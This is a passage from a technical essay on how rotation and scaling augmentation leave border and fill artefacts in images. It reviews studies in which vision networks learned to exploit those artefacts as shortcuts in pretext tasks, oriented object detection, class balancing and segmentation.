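Every scaling factor below 1 leaves an empty frame around the picture, so shrinking has no artefact-free case like rotation by a right angle. Qiu and colleagues also asked models whether two pictures showed the same thing when one was scaled by a factor of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The white frame covers 99% of the picture at the smallest factor and 19% at the largest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.81% on photographs, where the frame is visible, and 82.56% on Omniglot, where it isn't. The paper attributes such gaps to the familiar content of photographs. That is plausible, and the false pairs had the same frames as the true ones, but the photographs differ from Omniglot in both content and frame visibility, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

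Lindeberg and colleagues have built test collections that show the same contrast for scaling. They aim to build networks that learn objects at one size and recognise them at others. In *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, Jansson and Lindeberg (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs at their original size and tested them on copies rescaled by factors from 1/2 to 2. They filled the space around shrunken photographs by mirroring the picture at its edges. At a factor of 1/2, these reflections make up three quarters of the frame. Jansson and Lindeberg warn that mirroring adds its own artefacts to the image.

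An ordinary convolutional network fell to about 40% accuracy at the smallest size and 30% at the largest. Jansson and Lindeberg's best designs, which process each picture at several sizes with the same weights, stayed above 70% at the smallest size and reached about 50% at the largest. Since these networks trained on pictures of only one size, they could not have learned a link between the amount of mirroring and the size of the object. The mirroring and the loss of detail could still have confused them in the test.

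Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, made two rescaled collections, again with factors from 1/2 to 2. The first uses Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothes on a black background. They rescaled each picture and padded it with black to 72 by 72 pixels. Even the largest copy, 56 pixels wide, has a black margin of eight pixels on each side, and the added black continues the original background without a visible edge.

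The second collection uses CIFAR-10 in frames of 64 by 64 pixels, again with mirroring. A photograph at its original size fills a quarter of this frame, and at a factor of 1/2 it fills a sixteenth. At a factor of 2 it fills the whole frame, and there are no reflections. The position of the mirror line therefore gives the scale factor, just as the width of a black border would.

The networks were again trained at a single size. Their accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 4 to 7 points when the garments shrank to half size and hardly changed when they doubled. On CIFAR-10 it fell by 8 to 10 points at half size and 7 to 9 at double size. Perzanowski and Lindeberg name the mirroring as one possible cause of the weaker result on CIFAR-10, together with background textures and other properties of the photographs. Mirroring could still have contributed to the drop at double size, where the pictures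 contain no reflection, because the training pictures were three quarters reflection and its absence is also a change.

A deeper network later did better on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, by about 7 points at the training size, up to 8.5 at smaller sizes and up to 12 at larger ones (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2026, *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*). The mirroring had not changed, so at least part of the earlier weakness was due to the network.

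The same paper adds a rescaled version of STL-10, a collection of larger photographs of animals and vehicles. Some of the originals came with artificial plain borders. Extending the photographs by mirroring would have copied these borders, so Perzanowski and Lindeberg first removed them. They also discarded many blurred, badly lit, off-centre or obscured pictures, and the cleaning reduced the collection by about 10%. They then used mirroring to extend the test photographs to 192 by 192 pixels but left the training photographs at 96 by 96, so even test photographs at the original scale have reflected surroundings that most training photographs lack.

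## Why does a model that must predict the transformation learn to read the border?

In some tasks the network must report the transformation itself, for example by estimating a photograph's tilt or drawing tilted boxes around ships in aerial pictures. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on unlabelled pictures by solving a pretext task, a made-up problem whose answers a program can generate automatically. The program might rotate each picture, and the network has to predict the angle. Nobody needs the angle, but the network may learn features (internal measurements of a picture) that later help with useful tasks such as naming objects. Other methods add a term to the loss, the error score that training lowers, to reward features that make it possible to recover the rotation or scale.

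### An answer key in the corners

The program rotates the picture by a random angle θ, then scores the network's prediction against θ. For rotations of up to 45° either way, the empty corners are enough to determine θ to within about 0.7° in a 201-pixel photograph, as calculated earlier.

The border is easier to use than the scene, and it also indicates the rotation more accurately. Photographers seldom hold a camera exactly level, so most scenes start with a small tilt ε and have a tilt of θ + ε after the rotation. A network that judged the scene's tilt perfectly would answer θ + ε and be wrong by ε. If ε is typically 2°, training can't bring the typical error of a network that relies on the scene much below 2°, whereas a network that reads the corners can get below 1°.

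The border is a better cue than the scene, especially for scale. Gidaris and colleagues point out that people usually photograph objects upright but at all sorts of sizes. A small dog may be in a shrunken photograph or may have stood far from the camera. The model often can't tell which from the scene, but it can read the scale from the width of the empty frame around a shrunken photograph.

### Why training finds the border first

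Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. Every photograph turned by 30° has the same black triangles in the same places, so nearly every picture pushes the weights towards detecting them. Evidence from the scene differs from picture to picture. It might be the horizon in a seascape or the position of a dog's legs, each of which takes several layers to recognise.

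Once the network can read the border, training does little to teach it anything else. Suppose it chooses among four angles and gives the right one a probability p. Under the usual loss, −log p, the gradient with respect to the right answer's score has magnitude 1 − p. That magnitude is 0.75 when the network is guessing (p = 0.25) and 0.01 when reading the border has raised p to 0.99, which is 75 times smaller.

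Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, measured how an easy cue of this kind affects a network's features. They trained networks to tell whether a CIFAR-10 photograph had been turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, then froze the features and trained a simple classifier on them to name the object. With ordinary photographs, the classifier was right 81.8% of the time. When they added a small arrow that revealed the orientation, accuracy fell to 17.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. A slight shift between the colour channels, which also revealed the orientation, lowered accuracy to 19.3%.

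Minderer and colleagues then added a second network, called a lens. They trained it to make the rotation task harder by making small changes to each picture, with a penalty for changing the picture too much. The lens learned to remove both cues, and accuracy recovered to 76.8% with the arrow and 73.5% with the colour shift. The task and the photographs were otherwise the same, so the added cues caused the drop in accuracy. Neither cue was a border, but black corners also give the direction in a simple, regular form, so they are likely to cause a similar drop wherever they are visible.

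### RotNet and right angles

The four-way task that Minderer and colleagues used comes from Gidaris and colleagues, whose network is known as RotNet. They argue that a network can't tell which way up a photograph is without recognising the objects in it and knowing how they usually stand. They used only right angles because that argument fails if the rotation leaves a simpler clue.

Gidaris and colleagues also tried eight angles, at steps of 45°. The diagonal turns leave empty corners, which they say can easily indicate the rotation, so they cropped those pictures to a central square that excluded the corners. A classifier using the resulting features labelled 88.51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 89.06% with four angles. To explain the difference, they suggest that eight angles may be too hard to tell apart and that the diagonal turns may leave visual artefacts. The second reason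 is plausible even after cropping, because only the diagonal turns soften the picture, and a network could use that softness to distinguish them from the other four. But we can't tell from a gap of half a point how much each reason contributed. They also didn't test a version with the black corners left in, so we don't know how much the corners would have lowered accuracy.

There is better evidence that the right-angle task worked as intended. Every 20 epochs (passes through the data), Gidaris and colleagues trained a new object classifier on the features the network had learned so far. As the network got better at recognising rotations, its features became more useful for recognising objects. A network that relied on an artefact would get better at recognising rotations without its features becoming much more useful for recognising objects, like the networks trained with the arrow.

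Rotating by right angles doesn't remove clues that were already in the photograph. Minderer and colleagues found that networks can use logos and watermarks to predict an ImageNet picture's orientation, and their lens learned to conceal these. Other suspected shortcuts have been harder to confirm. Saranchuk and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Effect of Rotation Angle in Self-Supervised Pre-training is Dataset-Dependent*, proposed that at particular angles a network could recognise a rotated picture from the directions of its edges alone, but concluded that their experiments did not seem to support this.

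### Fifty-four transformations of a knee

In *SKID*, Manna, Bhattacharya and Pal (2021) wanted features for diagnosing knee injuries from magnetic resonance (MR) scans. As one possible pretext task, they transformed single frames and trained a network to predict which transformation they had applied. Each transformation combined one of three rotations (−15°, 0° or 15°), one of three horizontal and one of three vertical shifts (a tenth of the frame either way, or none), and one of two scale factors (1 or 1.2), which makes 54 possible answers.

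They examined the trained network with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contributed most to an answer. In the six frames they show, two from each viewing direction, the map mainly highlights empty regions, edges and corners. They concluded that the network had found a shortcut and learned no useful features, and switched to a pretext task in which the network predicts how the pieces of a frame have been shuffled.

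Their explanation is plausible, but the heat maps don't establish it. They cover only six frames, and a heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not what it would do without them. A network might also use the edges for a legitimate reason, since measuring how far a knee has shifted means comparing its position with the frame. Manna and colleagues did not train or test the network on frames without empty regions, which would have shown how much it depended on those regions.

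The 54 answers allow another check. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.2 pushes it past each side of the frame by a tenth of the frame's width. If the program enlarges before it shifts, a shift of a tenth leaves no part of the frame empty. The nine enlarged frames without rotation therefore have no empty regions, and neither does the untouched frame. A network that could read only empty regions could not tell these ten answers apart, so a network's accuracy on them would help show whether it uses anything else.

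### How the border leaks the angle in aerial pictures

The clearest measurement comes from oriented object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object, tilted to match it. *H2RBox* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that tilted boxes cost about 37% more to annotate than level ones, and presents a method that learns to draw tilted boxes from level ones alone.

Suppose that a ship of length w and width h lies at an angle θ. The level box around it has

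width = w|cos θ| + h|sin θ| and height = w|sin θ| + h|cos θ|.

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many tilted boxes fit the same level box. H2RBox therefore also processes a copy of the picture rotated by a random angle Δ. The ship lies at an angle φ in the copy, which adds two equations but only one unknown. Two solutions remain, the true box and its mirror image. A consistency loss excludes the mirror image by requiring the network to satisfy φ − θ = Δ.

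The method depends on the network not knowing Δ. It processes the two pictures separately with the same weights, and the intended way to give consistent answers is to find the ship's real direction in both. But rotating the copy leaves black corners, and these reveal Δ. Yang and colleagues warn of this leak without working out what a network would do with it. One simple rule that would satisfy both losses is to draw the tightest box whose sides are parallel to the edges of the photograph:

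1. In the original picture, the photograph's edges are level, so the rule gives a level box. This matches the annotation exactly.
2. In the copy, the black corners show that the photograph's edges slope at Δ. The rule gives the same box turned by Δ, which is what the consistency loss requires.
3. Both losses are now zero, whichever way the ship points.
4. A test picture has no black corners, so the network draws a level box around a tilted ship.

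H2RBox excludes predictions made inside the black corners from the consistency loss. This doesn't stop the leak, because the corners are still in the image the network uses to compute its other boxes.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which fills the corners by reflecting the picture. The second crops both pictures to a central square with sides 1/√2 times the original, which leaves no empty corners at any angle but discards half the area. They compared the results on DOTA, a collection of aerial pictures. Average precision (AP) is a score out of 100 for finding the objects without false alarms. AP50 counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%, AP75 requires 75%, and plain AP averages over thresholds from 50% to 95%. The last row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper.

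| Training of H2RBox | AP | AP50 | AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black corners | 20.17 | 51.76 | 12.91 |
| Black corners, then cropping | 33.72 | 63.95 | 30.00 |
| Reflection | 35.92 | 67.31 | 32.78 |
| Reflection, then cropping | 33.60 | 64.09 | 30.02 |
| No consistency loss | 12.63 | 37.13 | 7.54 |

The consistency loss raised AP by 23.3 points with reflection fill but by only 7.5 with black corners. Cropping away the black corners recovered most of the difference, even though it halved the picture, and after cropping the choice of fill hardly mattered. Reflection without cropping did best, by 2.2 points, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the larger pictures.

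The losses are consistent with the leak. Black corners lowered the score by 23% at the lenient threshold and by 61% at the strict one, as one would expect if the network still found the objects but drew their boxes at the wrong angle. The test pictures had no black corners, so the harm must have occurred during training. The paper doesn't report which angles the network predicted after training with black corners, but a large excess of level boxes would support the rule described above.

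Black corners might also have harmed training in some other way, for instance by wasting part of each picture. This is less likely to explain the whole 16-point loss, because a later version of the method lost far less with black corners. *H2RBox-v2* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains the network to learn an object's direction from its mirror symmetry. Flipping a picture upside down must reverse the predicted angle, and rotating the picture must change the predicted angle by the amount of the rotation. With black corners, this version scored 40.49 AP on DOTA, against 40.69 with reflection, and 55.90 against 58.03 on HRSC, a small collection of ship pictures.

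A simple account of shortcuts doesn't explain the second version well, however. A network could still satisfy both of that version's requirements by reporting the slope of the photograph's edges. An upright photograph and its flipped copy both have a slope of 0°, and a copy rotated by any angle has a slope equal to that angle. The small losses suggest that the network mostly didn't do this, although the border still contained a perfect answer. So whether a network uses a border depends on more than whether the border contains the answer, and it has to be measured for each method.

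### Cropping for shifts and changes of size

The border is harder to avoid with shifts and scaling, which have no equivalent of the right-angle turn. Yang, Das and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem twice in *Distribution Estimation to Automate Transformation Policies for Self-Supervision*. To choose pretext tasks automatically, they first looked for the transformations a dataset already contained. A generator network transformed a few typical pictures, and a discriminator network was trained to distinguish the results from the rest of the dataset. If the discriminator could no longer do so, the generator had presumably matched the natural spread of angles and sizes.

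When the generator rotated an upright dog to match a tilted one, it left black corners that the dataset's pictures didn't have. Yang, Das and colleagues call these corners a crucial hint for the discriminator and report that the generator often settled on a meaningless range of transformations. They responded by cropping the transformed pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, or from 256 by 256 to 196 by 196. They chose the cropped sizes by trial.

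The crops are slightly too large to remove every black corner. When a 32-pixel picture is rotated by 45°, the largest central square without black corners is 22.6 pixels wide, so a 24-pixel crop keeps four tiny black triangles, which cover about 0.65% of the crop. Some black remains at every angle between about 26° and 64°. Yang, Das and colleagues still report accurate estimates after cropping, so either the remaining triangles did little harm or few pictures were rotated by angles in that range.

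The same problem arose in the pretext tasks. For rotation they used right angles, like RotNet. For shifts and scaling they cropped by an amount that depended on the task. For example, a shift of 3 pixels in a 32-pixel picture leaves a 3-pixel band, which a central crop of 26 by 26 removes. The cropping shows that they expected the border to matter in pretext tasks, but they did not measure how much it matters, because they did not compare these tasks with uncropped versions.

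Another approach is to leave the artefact in and make it useless as a clue. *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics* (2020) trains a classifier to recognise several transformations, one of which uses a network to repaint part of the picture. The repainting leaves faint marks that the classifier could learn to recognise. The method therefore also passes random patches of untransformed pictures through the repainting network, which reproduces them with similar marks. It treats half of the original pictures this way before rotating them. The marks then appear under several labels, so they no longer identify a single one. Cropping can't neutralise marks inside a picture, such as the tilted JPEG grid that Woehrer's networks learned to detect.

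### Losses that reward equivariance

Many recent self-supervised methods train a network to give similar features for differently altered copies of one picture. This encourages invariance but discards information about position and angle that some tasks need. Researchers have therefore added losses that keep this information.

Torpey and Klein (2024), in *Affine Transformation Estimation Improves Visual Self-Supervised Learning*, added a small module to three such methods, SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins. The program applies a random affine map to a picture, combining shifts and shears with rotations of up to 90° either way and scale factors from 0.7 to 1.3. The module estimates the map from the difference between the features before and after. Torpey and Klein then tested the features by training simple classifiers on three collections of photographs. The module improved accuracy in all nine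 combinations of method and collection, for example from 46.11% to 52.29% for BYOL on CIFAR-10.

To test whether the empty background mattered, they also repeated the training with each transformed picture cropped to the largest upright rectangle that contained no background. Cropping lowered accuracy in seven of the nine cases and raised it in two, and never changed it by more than about 2 points. With cropping, the module still improved all nine results, by 0.5 to 5.6 points, so its benefit doesn't depend on a visible border.

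This doesn't show that the module ignores the border when there is one. Torpey and Klein compared how well the features worked for classifying objects, not how accurately the module estimated the transformation with and without the border. The main loss trains the features in both cases, so they could stay useful even if the module relied on the corners to estimate the transformation. Cropping also removes part of the scene and changes the apparent size of what remains, which could hide a benefit from removing the border.

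Unlike a network that sees only one picture, their module can compare the picture before and after the transformation. If the scene was already tilted by ε, the comparison cancels that tilt, giving (θ + ε) − ε = θ. The module can then estimate θ as accurately from the scene as from the border. This may be one reason the border seems to do less harm here than in H2RBox, which processes its two pictures separately.

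The same possibility makes the high scores in other work on equivariance harder to interpret. *Equivariant Representation Learning for Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Learning via Image Reconstruction* (Wang, Krajsek and Scharr, 2024) tested how well a small network could recover the rotation between two copies of an ImageNet picture from their features. The score was R², the share of the variation in the true angles that the estimates explain. An earlier method trained specifically on rotation reached 0.990. The paper's own method, which has to reconstruct one copy with the help of the other and never receives the angle, reached 0.862. The paper does not describe how the software filled the corners.

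Wang, Quercia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation*, raised the score to 0.998 with rotations of up to 45° either way. If the test angles were spread evenly over that range, the typical error was about 1.2°. A model could reach this score either by reading a black border or by comparing the two scenes themselves.

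Their training method could even reward the network directly for encoding the border. When the program rotates a picture by 30°, the network must also reconstruct it at 10° and 20°, and the loss compares each reconstruction with the real picture pixel by pixel. If the fill is black, the network has to reconstruct the black triangles too. They cover about 7% of a square frame at 10° and 12% at 20°, so features that record the border's position lower the loss whether or not they record anything about the scene. One could test how much of the 0.998 comes from the border by recovering the angles again from pictures masked to the same circle at every angle.

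## How can the artefact help a classifier when it says nothing about the class?

The corners directly help a network trained to predict rotation, but it is less obvious how they would help one trained to classify animals. If a program rotates dogs and cats by angles from the same range, a picture whose corners slope at 30° is no more likely to show a dog than a picture with any other corners.

To state this objection precisely, let Y be the class and A the artefact. Suppose that all the pictures have the same shape, that the program chooses each angle without regard to the picture or its class, and that the fill is a constant colour. Then A depends only on the angle, and

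P(Y = y | A = a) = P(Y = y)

for every class y and every form a that the artefact can take. A classifier that received only the corners could do no better than always naming the most common class.

There are two ways round this. The program may not treat the classes alike, in which case the equation fails. And a real classifier receives the corners together with the scene. Let I(Y; A) be the information that A gives about Y, and let S be whatever the network has managed to measure in the scene. The information in both together is

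I(Y; S, A) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; A | S),

where the last term is what A adds once S is known. Independence makes I(Y; A) zero, but I(Y; A | S) can still be positive.

### Rotating one class more than another

Datasets often contain far more pictures of some classes than of others, and a common remedy is to add altered copies of pictures from the rare classes. The survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists this among the uses of augmentation.

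Suppose a dataset has 900 pictures of a common class and 100 of a rare one. Someone adds 800 rotated copies of the rare pictures, with black corners, so that each class has 900. A classifier that labels pictures with black corners as rare and all others as common would be right about the 900 common pictures and the 800 copies, and wrong only about the 100 rare originals. Its accuracy would be 1,700 out of 1,800, or 94.4%, without using the scene at all.

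| Test pictures | Accuracy of the rule | Share of rare cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Made like the training data | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| No artefacts, 900 common and 100 rare | 90% | 0% |
| No artefacts, equal numbers | 50% | 0% |
| All rotated, equal numbers | 50% | 100%, but the rule also calls every common picture rare |

Anyone who split the enlarged dataset at random would see only the first row. Always answering "common" would score the same 90% as the second row, even though that score looks respectable.

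The corners also undo the balancing. Among the training pictures with full corners, common ones still outnumber rare ones nine to one. A network that uses the corners can therefore favour the common class on clean pictures as strongly as it could without the added copies.

A real network would probably learn more than this rule. The rule misclassifies the 100 rare originals, and those errors would still train the network to recognise the rare class from the scene. But the 800 copies, which were meant to reinforce that training, would add little to it once the network could classify them by their corners.

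The tilt of the scene also identifies the copies, so hiding the corners doesn't solve the problem. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that networks learn to associate rotation with a class when all the rotated training pictures carry that label. They kept black triangles out of their pictures because these could have become the cue instead. The remedy is to rotate both classes at the same rate. If the program also rotates 800 of the 900 common pictures, rare pictures make up half of those with empty corners and half of those without.

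Some researchers deliberately make augmentation depend on the class. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) describes a method that learns a separate range of rotation for each class. On MNIST, it learned to keep 6s and 9s within 45° of upright and to rotate the other digits further. This keeps 6s and 9s distinguishable, but it also means that any digit rotated more than 45° can't be a 6 or a 9. The corners left by rotation are invisible on MNIST, but on photographs the border would show the rotation, and a network could easily use it to narrow down the class.

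### What happened with generated pictures

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) studies a close parallel in which the extra pictures come from an image generator instead of a rotation. In its example, most landbirds in a dataset appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so someone balances the dataset by adding generated pictures of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The numbers now match, but most of the landbirds on water are generated and most of the waterbirds on water are real. Image generators leave faint traces that a network can detect, and a picture with water probably shows a landbird if it has those traces and a waterbird if it doesn't.

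They prove that no choice of added pictures removes this link completely. If Y is the class, B is the background and G records whether a picture is real or generated, P(Y | B, G) always differs from P(Y). The worked example suggests that this is because adding pictures doesn't change the imbalance among the original ones. Rotation allows a solution that generation doesn't, because a program can put the same artefact on the original pictures of every class.

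Qraitem and colleagues then compared two ways of using the generated pictures, on two face datasets and one animal dataset. The first mixed them with the real pictures. The second trained the network on a balanced set of generated pictures and then on the real ones, so a picture's source could not help the network within either stage. With ordinary training, the two-stage method matched or beat mixing on every dataset and at every level of imbalance. On UTK-Face, one of the face datasets, it beat mixing by over 10% when 95% of a class belonged to the majority group.

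The result fits the shortcut explanation, but it could have another cause. Training in stages ends with only real pictures, which might help on real test pictures even if the network had never used the generator's traces.

Processing traces can become linked to a class too. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) discusses programs that learn to tell generated pictures from photographs. If the training photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are PNG files, which have no compression traces, a program can sort them by file type. Randomly compressing training pictures as JPEGs breaks the link. Rotated copies of pictures from a rare class carry a similar trace, because interpolation softens the copies but not the originals.

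Some training methods may favour such cues. Label smoothing trains a classifier to be slightly less than certain of the right answer, and Mixup trains it on blends of two pictures and their labels. *For Better or For Worse?* (2024) trained a simple linear classifier to tell two classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. One input value in each training picture was altered so that it was the same within each class and different between the two. Under label smoothing or Mixup, the classifier learned to use only that value. The paper attributes this to both methods favouring features that vary little within a class. Black corners only partly fit that description in the worked example, because 100 of the rare pictures lack them and their shape changes with the angle.

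### A fill copied from the picture

A program that treats every class alike can still produce an artefact that differs by class if it fills empty areas with pixels copied from the picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case in a network that recognises 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC photographs. The network needed square inputs, so the program shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels, filled the rest of the square by repeating the edge pixels, and cut out pieces of 227 by 227 pixels. For a photograph one and a half times as wide as it is high, the repeated pixels make up about a quarter of the central piece.

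Photographs of flying aeroplanes usually have sky at the top and bottom, so their padding was mostly smooth and blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a heat map for each answer and grouped similar maps automatically. In one small group of aeroplane pictures, the strongest support for the classifier's answer came from the padding at the top and bottom.

They then changed the padding. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the network's average score for "aeroplane", and random noise lowered it most. On pictures without an aeroplane, sky-blue padding raised the "aeroplane" score. The network had learned to treat a smooth, sky-coloured border as partial evidence for an aeroplane. Unfamiliarity with other kinds of padding could explain the lower scores, but it doesn't easily explain the higher ones.

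Most of the evidence the classifier used for "aeroplane" still came from the aeroplane itself, not the border. The padding came from making the pictures square, not from rotating them, but rotation with a replicating fill creates the same kind of border because it smears the edge pixels into the empty corners. The colour and smoothness of those corners may be quite informative about the class, even though the angle is unrelated to it.

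### Using the angle as a correction

A measurement can improve a prediction without predicting anything by itself. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) cites work on the subject going back to 1941. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual.

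The simplest version is a subtraction, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) sets out with two measurements:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

Here s is the quantity of interest and d is a disturbance. The second measurement contains no information about s, but subtracting it from the first gives s exactly.

Rotation augmentation can create the same situation. Suppose a network has to distinguish upright telegraph poles from equally common poles that lean 20° to the left. The augmentation rotates each photograph by an angle θ, drawn uniformly between −45° and 45°. In the rotated photograph, an upright pole slopes at θ and a leaning one at 20° + θ.

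- The corners alone give θ, which is the same for both kinds of pole on average, so a classifier that uses only the corners is right 50% of the time.
- The slope of the pole alone runs from −45° to 45° for upright poles and from −25° to 65° for leaning ones. These ranges overlap for 70 of their 90 degrees, so the best classifier that uses only the slope is right 61% of the time.
- The slope of the pole minus the angle given by the corners is 0° or 20°, and a classifier that uses it is always right.

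A pole that slopes at 20° in a picture may be an upright pole that the program turned by 20° or a leaning pole that it didn't turn. The corners of the picture show whether the program turned it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which the class and the suppressor both affect a third measurement and are no longer independent once that measurement is known. I(Y; A | S) can therefore be positive while I(Y; A) is zero.

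A person would compare the pole with the ground, which works however the picture came to be tilted. Subtracting the angle read from the corners works only on rotated files. If a photographer tilts the camera by 20°, the scene still fills the corners, so the angle read from them is 0° and the rule classifies every upright pole as leaning.

### A classifier that turns the picture back

A dog is a dog at any angle, so the corners can't add anything for a perfect classifier, because the scene already determines the class. They can only help a network that has not learned to recognise tilted dogs well enough from the scene. Such networks are common, and one can imagine an extreme case built from three parts:

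1. The first part reads the angle a(x) from the corners of the picture x. If the corners are full, it gives 0°.
2. The second part turns the picture back by that angle.
3. The third part, c, is an ordinary classifier that can recognise only upright objects.

Suppose augmentation rotates images by less than 45° in either direction. When the program rotates a file by 30°, the first part measures 30°, the second undoes the rotation, and c receives an image of an upright dog with the corners missing. The same correction happens at every other angle in the range, so the answers don't change and the classifier seems invariant. When the camera is tilted by 30°, the first part measures 0° and c receives an image of a tilted dog.

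The loss could be severe. Tuggener and colleagues trained car networks on upright pictures, and these networks failed almost completely beyond 20° of tilt. With a corner reader in front of it, such a network could do almost as well on files rotated by 30° as on upright ones, yet fail on almost every photograph taken with a camera tilted by 30°.

Training might favour this solution because genuine invariance reduces accuracy. In the same study, networks trained on rotated pictures did worse on upright ones. A network that first corrected for the angle could avoid much of that loss. It could use the angle to determine which filters the later layers rely on, with some filters for dogs tilted to the left and others for dogs tilted to the right, without literally rotating anything.

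If augmentation rotates pictures through the full 360°, the corners of a square picture give the angle only modulo 90°. Turning the picture back by that angle therefore leaves the dog upright, on either side or upside down, and the third part has to recognise dogs in four orientations. That is still much easier than recognising them at every angle. On photographs from a tilted camera, such a classifier would do best near multiples of 90° and worst about halfway between them. The frame around a shrunken picture gives the scale without this ambiguity.

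There is good evidence that networks can carry out the first of these three steps. Woehrer trained networks to report the angle, and they learned to read it from the tilted JPEG grid. How much they relied on the grid depended on the amount of training data. With 1,474 training pictures, the grid only sharpened the estimates of some models. With 83,000, Woehrer found that models that chose among separate angle classes used it for the fine part of the angle. These models had seemed better than models that output a continuous angle, but on pictures saved again as JPEGs, which mostly hides the tilted grid, two kinds of continuous model beat them in every comparison with the same underlying network.

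But those networks were trained to find the angle. Woehrer's results don't show that a network trained only to classify animals would detect the grid, let alone use it to correct the picture. More generally, *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) notes that most studies of augmentation compare scores such as accuracy, and that there is little research on how augmentation changes the patterns a network learns.

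### Channels that respond to the edge

In *Deep-Learning-Enabled Fast Optical Identification and Characterization of Two-Dimensional Materials*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2019) looked inside a network and found that rotation augmentation had affected it. They trained networks to find flakes of 13 materials, some only one layer of atoms thick, in microscope pictures. The networks label every pixel with a material or as background. One kind of augmentation used only mirror flips and right-angle turns. The other turned each picture by a new random angle in every epoch and padded the empty parts.

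Han and colleagues examined the networks' channels, each of which maps where a learned feature occurs in the picture. A circular region appeared in these maps after training with random rotation, but not after training with flips and right-angle turns. They attribute the circle to the padding, which is consistent with the geometry. A pixel within half the frame's width of the centre contains part of the original picture at every angle, while the pixels outside that circle, about 21% of the frame, are empty at some angles.

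The networks trained with random rotation also had channels that responded only to the perimeter of the picture. Han and colleagues found three in one of these networks, among the 512 channels of the deepest layer they analysed. Such channels were much less prominent after training with flips and right-angle turns. Han and colleagues believe that the perimeter channels compensate for the circle, because it had mostly disappeared by the final layers and the network labelled the flakes correctly.

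The network design was the same in both cases, so the comparison supports the claim that random rotation made the networks more sensitive to the border. The idea that the perimeter channels compensate for the circle is an interpretation. Switching off these channels and checking whether the circle returned in the output would have tested it, but the paper reports no such experiment. The paper also does not show that these channels measure the angle. Random rotation gave the best accuracy of the methods tried, so the sensitivity to the border did no visible harm on the test pictures, which came from the same collection as the training pictures.

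### Padding inside the network

A convolutional network also adds its own border. A filter three pixels wide, centred on the outermost pixel, reaches one pixel beyond the picture, where there is no value. Most networks supply a zero there, at every layer, so that the feature maps don't shrink. This zero padding is different from the fill that augmentation puts into empty corners, though the two are easy to confuse, especially as both are often 0. The fill is part of the picture and depends on the rotation, whereas the network adds padding to every picture, clean or rotated, and cropping the picture only moves the padding to the new edge.

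Zero padding therefore can't reveal the angle, but it can reveal how far a pixel is from the border. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead a network that outlines lesions (damaged patches of skin) in photographs. Photographers usually centre the lesion, so the pixels near the edge of the training images are nearly always healthy skin. The network can learn to label pixels near the padding as background, whatever they look like.

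To test this, Lin, Weng and colleagues cut each photograph into quarters and kept one at random, so that lesions often reached the edge. They trained one network on the original photographs and another on the quarters, then tested both on quarters. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines in bands at increasing distance from the centre. The overlap fell towards the edge for the network trained on whole photographs, which marked almost no pixels there as lesion. For the network trained on quarters, the overlap did not depend on distance.

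The second network had the same zero padding, so padding alone doesn't cause the failure. The failure requires a link between position and class, like the link between corners and class in the example of the rare pictures. Random cropping breaks that link. The experiment doesn't show how much the padding contributed, because the first network had hardly ever trained on lesions cut off by the frame and might have missed them for that reason. Comparing zero padding with reflection inside the network would help separate these explanations. Lin, Weng and colleagues suggest that reflection would weaken the shortcut but don't report a test of it.

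Their account also qualifies the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that a convolutional network could not have learned to sort stars and moons by position. Such a network has no information about where a pixel lies in the picture unless it uses padding. Padding provides that information at least in a band around the edge, which widens with every layer.

### Unfamiliar corners

A network may also make mistakes on images with black corners because it has never seen them. For example, one trained only on upright photographs might take a black triangle for part of a roof. Such a network makes more errors when the artefact is present, whereas a network that relies on the artefact as a shortcut makes more errors when it is missing.

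Unfamiliar pictures can lower a network's accuracy just as a shortcut can, however. If a network has trained only on pictures that a program rotated, every tilted scene it has seen had empty corners. A photograph from a tilted camera shows a tilted scene with full corners, and the network might do worse on this new combination even if it never used the corners to work out the angle. A drop in accuracy on such photographs is therefore ambiguous without a control model trained on pictures that also have empty corners, but whose corners give no information about the angle.

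## Which ways of hiding or filling the border work, and what do they leave behind?

Rotating square images only by multiples of 90 degrees avoids empty corners. At any other angle, the corners have to be covered, cropped out or filled with something less conspicuous. People use all of these methods in both training and testing. Most of them deal with the border but leave the processing traces inside the image.

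### Right-angle turns

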